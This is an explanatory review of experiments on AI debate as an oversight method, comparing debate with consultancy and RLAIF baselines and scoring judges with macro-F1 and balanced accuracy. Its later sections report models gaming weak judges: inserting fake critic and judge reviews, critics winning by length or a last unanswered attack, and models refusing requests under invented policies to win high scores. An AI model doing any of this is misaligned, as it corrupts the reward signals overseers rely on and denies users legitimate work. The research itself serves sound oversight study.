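Adopting the model's answer is equivalent to labeling every solution correct. On code and logic, judges labeled 78% to 92% of solutions correctly after debates, 12 to 29 points better than accepting every solution. But rejecting a program leaves the judge with no replacement, unlike rejecting one of two prepared answers, which selects the other. The better labels would improve a training signal but would not by themselves solve more problems.

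### A score for both kinds of mistake

Proposers were right more often than wrong, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore reported macro-F1, which scores "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separately and averages the two:

F1 for "correct" = 2 × right acceptances / (2 × right acceptances + all mistakes)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2 × right rejections / (2 × right rejections + all mistakes)

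The published error rates imply that Opus 4.5, as the judge in full consultancy, rightly accepted 69 solutions, rightly rejected 14 and made 36 mistakes. Its F1 score is 79.3% (138/174) for "correct" and 43.8% (28/64) for "incorrect". The average of the two scores is 61.5%, although the judge's accuracy was 69.7%.

In a reply to a reader, the researchers illustrated the measure by saying that this judge always agreed with the consultant, which would give an accuracy of 60.8% and a macro-F1 of 37.8%. Those scores are correct for a judge who always agrees, but the real judge rejected 17 of the 119 solutions.

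### Eight pairings under two baselines

The table gives macro-F1 percentages from the June version of *When does debate help a weak judge*. The gains can differ by 0.1 from the differences between the rounded scores.

| Task and models | Full debate | Full consultancy | Opening-only consultancy | Gain over full | Gain over opening-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash | 90.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
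| Logic, Opus 4.6/4.5 | 77.3 | 61.5 | 62.1 | +15.7 | +15.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 69.0 | 53.5 | 64.1 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B/20B | 74.6 | 68.2 | 75.0 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | +3.4 | −5.0 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 83.3 | 69.2 | 66.1 | +14.0 | +17.2 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B/20B | 79.1 | 77.7 | 78.9 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 74.1 | 72.9 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

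The researchers count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate over full consultancy. Only four of those remain successes when the baseline is opening-only consultancy, as the gain for gpt-oss on mathematics disappears.

The change of baseline matters most in mathematics. With Qwen3.5-122B/35B, the proposer's speeches lowered the judge's score from 64.1 to 53.5, so 10.6 points of debate's 15.5-point gain only reverse that drop. A developer who already shows the judge a bare solution would gain 4.9 points by switching to debate. On code with the same two models, the speeches helped slightly, and opening-only consultancy is the easier baseline to beat.

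The logic gains are estimated less precisely than the code gains because they come from about 120 puzzles, compared with nearly 1,000 programming problems. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over full consultancy is 6 to 26 points for Opus on logic and 11 to 18 points for Qwen3.5-122B/35B on code.

The mathematics results also call for caution because the June experiments still graded final answers. The May version of *When does debate help a weak judge* had argued that problems graded only on the final answer were a poor test of debate, because models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. In such cases, a critic who exposes a bad step has found a real flaw without showing that the answer is wrong.

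### How advocacy changes the verdicts

The researchers read transcripts from the less capable pairings and found that full consultancy led to far more false agreement than either debate or opening-only consultancy. They published the most detailed error counts for code and logic, and Opus 4.5 gives the clearest example:

| What the judge reads | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
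|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 47 of 72 (65%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Solution and proposer's speeches | 69 of 72 (96%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 69.7% | 61.5% |
| Full debate | 71 of 72 (99%) | 22 of 47 (47%) | 80.7% | 77.3% |

The proposer's speeches led the judge to accept 22 more correct solutions and 14 more wrong ones. The judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points in both groups, and it was no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

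The baseline also affects the explanation of how debate helps. Debate's main benefit over full consultancy was that the judge accepted 11 fewer wrong solutions. Under debate, the judge accepted 24 more correct solutions and three more wrong ones than under opening-only consultancy. Someone who used only the first baseline would conclude that the critic makes this judge more skeptical, while someone who used only the second would conclude that debate makes it more trusting.

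The speeches can mislead the judge. On one logic puzzle, the proposer described its grid as four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The judge checked the rows of the answer against this description, found that they matched, and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. It never tested the description against the puzzle's third example, where the pattern fails. In at least 89% of false acceptances on the logic puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked the solution against that rule instead of the puzzle.

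### Gains that depend on the judge's instructions

Elasky and colleagues originally told the code judge to trace the program on an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, find a specific failing input before rejecting the program, and lean towards "correct" if in doubt. They then removed these four instructions and repeated only the judging, so the solutions and speeches stayed the same. They also tried the 122B model as the judge, which made the judge as capable as the debaters.

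| Judge | Instructions | Full debate | Full consultancy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 83.3 | 69.2 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 84.7 | 77.4 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 83.7 | 80.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 83.9 | 82.0 | +1.9 |

Debate's score stayed within 1.4 points in all four versions, while the baseline rose by up to 12.8 points. The last gain is too small to be statistically significant. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for the 35B judge and say an artificially low baseline had inflated the original estimate of 14.0.

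They thought the original instructions had made the judge reject too many correct programs, but the error rates they reported suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. In full consultancy under the original instructions, the judge wrongly rejected 3.5% of programs and wrongly accepted 16.0%. Avoiding every wrong rejection would have raised its macro-F1 to about 73%, short of the 77.4% it reached with the simpler instructions, so those instructions must also have helped it catch wrong programs.

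With gpt-oss on code, simpler instructions lowered every score by 2 to 7 points, partly because the judge more often wrote its verdict in a format the software couldn't read. Debate had no significant advantage for this pairing under either set of instructions.

### A second consultant and the cost of debate

A debate involves more writing than a consultancy, so some of its gain could come from the extra computation. To check this, the researchers ran a preliminary version of double consultancy on code. The consultants wrote their own programs and could give the same answer, whereas Arnesen and colleagues had assigned their consultants opposite answers. The judge labeled both programs.

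The researchers cite two differences from this test as evidence that a second consultant doesn't close the gap to debate: +2.1 points (p = 0.24) for Qwen3.5-122B/35B and −5.6 points (p = 0.003) for the smaller Qwen pair. Both figures compare two consultants with one, not with debate. For the larger pair, double consultancy scored 71.7, about 11.6 points below debate on a nearly identical set of problems.

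The test does not allow a reliable comparison with debate for the smaller pair. It used only one family of prompts, and single consultancy scored 69.4 in the test, compared with 74.1 in the main results.

Opening-only debate is better evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy doesn't come from extra computation. On code with Qwen3.5-122B/35B, it scored 84.6 against 69.2 for full consultancy, while using fewer tokens per problem (about 31,000 against 38,000).

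### Does macro-F1 favor debate?

Julian Michael, who had helped introduce forced consultancy in 2023, raised two objections in a discussion of the results. The first was that macro-F1 tends to be higher when verdicts are balanced. Judges are more inclined to agree with a consultant, so the measure could lower the consultancy score even if judges were no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

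Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One accepts half of the solutions and the other accepts 90%. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their macro-F1 scores are 50% and about 40%. (Michael put the second score at 18%, which doesn't match the definition of macro-F1, but the bias is real.)

Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite fault. Their stronger proposers were right 55% to 78% of the time, so accuracy overstates the skill of a judge who tends to agree. They also calculated how much of the gain random guessing could produce. On code with Qwen3.5-122B/35B, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debates and 86.4% after full consultancy. Judges who accepted solutions at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 49.8% and 48.7%, a difference of about 1 point, compared with 14 points in the experiment.

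Their other reply used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. With *h* and *d* again as the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers,

J = *h* − *d*.

A judge that guesses has a J of 0 however often it agrees. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between AI judges because, unlike macro-F1, it doesn't depend on how many of the test items are correct. In one of its examples, where 8.3% of items belong to the rarer class, macro-F1 ranks a judge with a J of 0.49 above one with a J of 0.61.

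They prefer to report J as balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong items:

balanced accuracy = ½ + (*h* − *d*)/2.

Balanced accuracy has the same formula as a judge's accuracy in forced consultancy. It therefore restores the even split that open consultancy removed, without making any model defend an answer it didn't choose. J also suits a reward label because it measures how much more often a correct solution earns the reward than a wrong one.

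The researchers' reply gives debate's gain over full consultancy in accuracy and balanced accuracy. The last column repeats the macro-F1 gains for comparison.

| Task and models | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6/4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | +2.5 | +6.3 | +15.5 |
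| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B/20B | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | +7.6 | +14.3 | +14.0 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B/20B | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The five gains that the researchers counted as successes are statistically significant on all three measures, so they don't result from the choice of macro-F1. On code and logic, balanced accuracy gives almost the same gains as macro-F1.

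Michael's objection is stronger for Qwen3.5-122B/35B on mathematics, where the gains are 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. These figures may not all describe the same verdicts. If the proposer was right 55% to 78% of the time, the gains in the two accuracy measures would allow a macro-F1 gain of at most about 12 points. The reply compares debate only with full consultancy, so it doesn't give the balanced-accuracy gains over opening-only consultancy on mathematics.

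### When the critic helped

All the debaters on code and logic were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this didn't predict where debate would help. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better at labeling solutions than the judge was without any speeches, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself instead of summarizing them.

The critic's decision to agree or disagree is a label, so its macro-F1 score can also be calculated from the published error rates. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

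| Task and models | Judge with solution only | Critic's own label | Full debate | Judge's own checking, full consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro/3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic, Opus 4.6/4.5 | 62.1 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 100% → 100% |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 66.1 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 99% → 98% |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B/20B | 78.9 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 82% → 31% |
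| Code, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 67% → 53% |

In the first three rows, the critic was much better than the judge, and debate brought the judge to about the critic's level. In the last two, the critic could add little or nothing. An AI model produced the checking rates by reading the transcripts, and no human verified its labels, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large for minor labeling errors to explain.

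A programming problem about building trees shows how much a critic can help a judge. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, and it rejected only totals below *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge rederived this minimum and tested three nodes with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. Without the critic, the judge had tested the sample inputs and a trivial case and accepted the program.

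With gpt-oss, a critic also correctly found that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for that case. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The table also allows a comparison that the researchers didn't make, between debate and a baseline that adopts the critic's label without using a judge. Where debate helped, it scored between 2.3 points below this baseline and 3.2 above it. The gain over consultancy therefore comes largely from a stronger model's opinion of the solution. The researchers suspect that the judge is often "just rubber stamping" the critic. On code with Qwen3.5-122B/35B, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong, although the critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems.

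Adopting the critic's label, like adopting the proposer's answer, works only as long as the stronger model is honest.

### A critic who can agree

Michael's second objection was that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an opponent. Michael called the protocol a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help, and argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

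When a critic can choose which side to take, its choice gives the judge a second opinion before it makes any argument. An opponent with an assigned side always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. They had used a free critic because Zachary Kenton suggested it as the fairest match for open consultancy. They plan to train models with both adversarial and cooperative debate. In cooperative debate, a proposer and critic who agree would earn nothing if right and both lose reward if wrong, which should discourage them from agreeing too easily.

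That answers the complaint about fairness but not the one about relevance. These gains show the value of an independent review by a model that is trying to be accurate, but not whether a judge could cope with a critic that is trying to win.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, later tried a more adversarial critic. The group used a judge's scores to choose among a proposer's solutions, and found that the choices were generally more accurate with a critic than with the judge alone. Selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's confidence in a solution made no significant further difference. The main tests covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small effect.

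## Baselines when debate is used for training

Most of the experiments so far measured how often a judge was right. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward that changes the model, and the developer wants to know whether the model's own answers have improved. Kenton and colleagues trained models this way in 2026. Once training is over, they keep only the model's first answer and discard the critic, any rebuttals and the verdict.

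When debate is used for training, the unassisted judge matters less as a baseline, since nobody plans to use the judge to answer questions. Judge accuracy can also be a misleading measure. Arcadia Alignment points out that training can work without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as its verdicts are informative enough on average to favor correct answers.

### The same model without a critic

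The natural baseline is the simplest form of RLAIF, which trains the same model on the same judge's verdicts without a critic. The ceiling is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic answer checker replaces the judge. The checker needs an answer key, so experimenters can measure the ceiling only on tasks where a developer wouldn't need debate.

The baseline without training that is most similar to RLAIF is opening-only consultancy, where the judge sees only a solution. Another team that trained debaters in 2026 calls its RLAIF baseline "consultancy", which is confusing because nobody assigns the model a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues introduced forced consultancy to imitate training that had gone badly, whereas experiments with an RLAIF baseline train the model and observe whether training goes badly.

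The baseline also resembles the trained adviser in Roger's open consultancy, although neither of these teams trained its judge first, as Roger had proposed.

### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.70% of the held-out problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

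In the debate runs, one model played both the proposer and the critic. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic responded to it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excessive length. The baseline left out the critic's turn. The ceiling run used the answer key for training, while the other runs used it only to measure the results.

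| Compared with | Its accuracy | Gain from debate (74.74%) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.70% | +8.0 points |
| The model trained on the judge's verdicts alone | 72.63% | +2.1 points |
| The model trained on verified answers | 77.30% | −2.6 points |

Debate gained 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, which is the 45% of the gap mentioned earlier. Using the judge's own score as the floor would raise the share to 76%, but it would also credit debate with everything the model learned from the judge without a critic. The 45% is therefore the better measure of what the critic added.

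It isn't a precise measure, though. The published margins of error imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.5 points for the gain over the baseline, and very roughly 17% to 74% for the share of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their margins are too narrow, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. There were also only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with verified answers. (The extra debate run didn't give debate another chance at a lucky high score, since the researchers pooled the runs instead of picking the best one.)

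The ceiling also depends on the amount of training data. The model trained on verified answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. With a fifth of the training set, both the ceiling and the baseline were lower on held-out problems. The 45% therefore applies to this set of problems, and there is no reason to expect the same share with a much larger or smaller one.

### Before and after the peak

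The scores for all three trained models come from the point in each run where accuracy on held-out problems was highest. Finding that point requires an answer key. A developer without one would see only the reward, and in the baseline the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

To track this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, *a* the share the judge accepts, and *h* and *d* the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. Then

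MCC = (*h* − *d*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))).

Suppose a model solves 73% of its problems throughout training. At first the judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Later the model learns to sound more convincing, and the rates rise to 98% and 80%. The average reward rises from 80% to 93% although the model solves no more problems than before, while the MCC drops from 0.61 to 0.32.

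In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily and the model's accuracy declined after its peak. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important in practice than the 2-point difference at the peak. They plot the later accuracies without printing them, so the second row of this table is invented, to show how much the choice of stopping point can matter:

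| When training stops | No critic | Debate | Verified answers | Gain from debate | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each run's peak (measured) | 72.63% | 74.74% | 77.30% | +2.1 points | 45% |
| Late in training (invented) | 66% | 74% | 77% | +8 points | 73% |

The peak comparison suits a developer who can check some answers and stop training in time, which may be common. With 500 checked problems, a developer could measure accuracy to within about 4 points, precisely enough to notice a collapse. The late comparison suits a developer who can't check any answers, the case debate is meant for.

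The way the baseline model fooled its judge was rather crude. It inserted comments in the voice of the judge or of the absent critic. This happened in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. One problem asks in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 is already done. The model answered 128, having assumed that letter 9 was always typed first after lunch. It then added a review from the critic ("Bob can't find flaws") and one from the judge. The judge accepted the answer. (The correct count is 704.)

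The baseline's instructions may have encouraged the model to impersonate the critic. The published instructions warn the proposer that an opponent named Bob will look for errors, and the baseline judge's instructions also mention Bob, although no critic takes part. Ordinary RLAIF would have no critic to impersonate. However, the model also impersonated the judge, so different wording would probably not have removed the problem.

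A more serious difference is the speed of training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly could start to exploit its judge later. The three baseline runs, which had no critic, differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tested debate's slower pace.

Some evidence suggests that slowness isn't the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues had proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training play each other. After about 40% of training, the later versions no longer had a consistent advantage, so both roles had mostly stopped improving while accuracy remained high. Debate's higher peak also points to a real effect, though a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a peak by itself. Running the baseline at the lower rate would test for this.

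### Changing the judge and the starting point

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline model exploited this judge sooner than it did the normal one. Debate did better than the baseline, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the normal judge without one. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

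In another variation, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the error, as an adviser in forced consultancy does half the time. Training overrode this instruction both with and without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The suggested reason is that solving the problem is an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

This gives some support to Roger's view that an adviser rewarded for being convincing will tend to choose correct answers. It also shows a limit to that view, because without a critic the model went on to exploit the judge. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor model of either stage. (Kenton and colleagues call the instruction a mild test, since a model with misaligned habits from earlier training might be harder to correct.)

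### Help for the critic, help for the baseline

Debate needed its own adjustments to beat the baseline. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues say accuracy collapsed in these runs. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and all three limits worked about equally well.

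The 74.74% therefore comes from a debate with a restricted critic. An unrestricted debate would probably have scored below the baseline. The researchers think debate training leads to exploitation of the judge unless the rules prevent it, but they acknowledge that a short limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

They also tried to improve the baseline in two ways. In the first, the judge saw two solutions by the same model and picked the better one, which earned the whole reward. This resembles double consultancy, the baseline against which debate lost most of its advantage in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. In training, this version did worse than the plain baseline, and the model exploited the judge faster.

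A likely reason is that the two solutions are often both right or both wrong. If a model is right 73% of the time and its attempts are independent, both solutions are correct in 53% of pairs and both are wrong in 7%. In those pairs, the judge's preference can only reward something other than a correct final answer. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the share of useful pairs would be below the remaining 39%. Arnesen and colleagues had avoided this by assigning the advisers opposite answers.

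In the second attempt, the model had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the plain baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics.

These failures make the plain baseline more credible, but they don't show that it was the best available. Kenton and colleagues mention two other remedies for reward hacking, updating the reward model during training and limiting how far the policy can move. They expect debate to hold up better as models improve, but they didn't compare it with either remedy. A penalty for impersonating the judge would also have been a simple counterpart to the critic's word limit.

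### Prompts tuned for one side

The team that calls its baseline "consultancy" ran a smaller experiment on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The proposer, the critic and the strong judge were all Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B. One version of debate ended after the critique, and the other added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

With the weak judge, both versions of debate fell between the floor (RLAIF without a critic) and the ceiling (training on verified answers), as the team had predicted. With the strong judge, the four runs were not clearly separated. This judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. The share of the floor-to-ceiling gap that debate recovered would mean very little here, because the floor and ceiling were so close.

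The team acknowledges a bias in its comparison. It was to some extent hoping for a positive result, and before training began it had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The consultancy baseline may therefore be weaker than it needed to be. Prompt wording can affect such comparisons a great deal. In the code experiments by Elasky and colleagues, simpler judge instructions raised the full consultancy baseline by 8 points and barely changed the debate score.

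The experiment also had only one run per condition and a limit of 768 tokens per turn, including private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues argue that the debaters were already close to their best on these problems, and that the team had to restrict them to short reasoning to leave room for improvement. The result for the weak judge is encouraging but can't establish the size of debate's gain.

The experiment shows why judge accuracy is the wrong measure for training. In the longer debates, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge began rejecting many correct solutions, and its accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, while the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

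The debate run produced a better proposer than the baseline did, although it would look like a failure if compared only by judge accuracy. This is possible because the training method compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct attempt still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one, so training favors it. A credulous judge who accepts 95% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones gives the same 15-point difference.

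### A proposer with more time to think

A critic also uses computation that the developer could instead spend on the proposer. Arcadia Alignment tested this alternative with best-of-*n* selection by the judge's scores as a stand-in for training. Raising *n* imitates stronger pressure to score well with the judge.

The group generated 50 solutions per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a solution has rank *k* among the 50, with 50 as the best score, the chance of its being selected from *n* random draws is

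(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With 10 draws, the top solution wins 18% of the time, and one of the top ten wins 89% of the time. Computing these chances allowed the group to study many levels of pressure with the same 50 solutions. For debate, it also generated 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost around $500 per question.

The baseline selected solutions by the judge's score, without a critic. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, stronger selection raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy, much as training had done in the DeepMind baseline. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier set of colored-grid puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. A weak judge without a critic can therefore be a good or bad source of reward, depending on the task.

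The group then added a second baseline, in which the proposer could reason for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together. The extra reasoning improved accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still beat this baseline on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but lost to it on miniF2F-Lean, where the model writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Arcadia Alignment suggests that these proofs depend mainly on long, step-by-step reasoning by the proposer. Adding a rebuttal made the miniF2F-Lean results worse.

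This baseline suggests that letting the proposer think longer is the better choice for the proofs. Without it, the benefit of a critic would have looked like evidence for debate. But the test doesn't show whether a critic would help a proposer that already has the larger budget, because the debates used proposers with reasoning turned off to save money.

The budgets weren't equal either. The baseline's extra thinking matched the length of one exchange, but the debate condition averaged each solution's score over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted beneath the results found that this averaging had a large effect by itself. Some of debate's lead on the other two tasks may therefore come from averaging over many critiques, which would take a lot of compute during real training.

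Another option is to give the judge more computation. On LiveCodeBench, the group let the judge reason before its verdict and vote eight times. This raised accuracy noticeably in the baseline without a critic but changed it little in the debates. Debate still had the higher accuracy, but its lead was smaller than with the original judge.

### A critic that doesn't learn

Comparing debate with a fixed critic tests whether the critic has to be trained, which a comparison with no critic can't show. A developer could add a fixed critic to RLAIF by writing a prompt. Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it depends on two players improving against each other, so this baseline tests a central part of the idea.

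The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs to be trained too. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic brought nearly all of the benefit. In early trials, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than the baseline without a critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Wu (2026), in *RLAC*, also found trained critics more effective than fixed ones for writing factual text and code. But in that method an external checker confirms whether the critic's objection is right, so the critic can't win with a false objection.

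The best-of-*n* method probably understates the value of a trained critic. It selects solutions to one question at a time, so a proposer can't discover a trick on one problem and use it on the next. Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. In real training, a fixed critic would face the same trick repeatedly without learning to expose it.

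### Tasks without an answer key

All of these training comparisons use tasks with checkable answers, but developers need debate most for tasks without them, such as open-ended research. For those tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest that results could be measured against the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training.

A baseline could look much better than it is if the judge used to train it was itself trained to imitate the final evaluator. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in a study that did not involve debate, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small models to judge as gpt-oss-120b would, used those judges to train other models, and then had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

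When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models soon learned to exploit them, as often happens, and the models' scores from the large judge fell. When the small judges reasoned first, the trained models earned very high scores from both the small and large judges by refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that the request violated, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

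The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If an experiment on debate measured its results this way, RLAIF without a critic could score above debate because its model had learned to fool both judges. Liu and colleagues had already seen such outputs in early trials and had added a rule against them to the large judge's instructions, but the models still fooled that judge.
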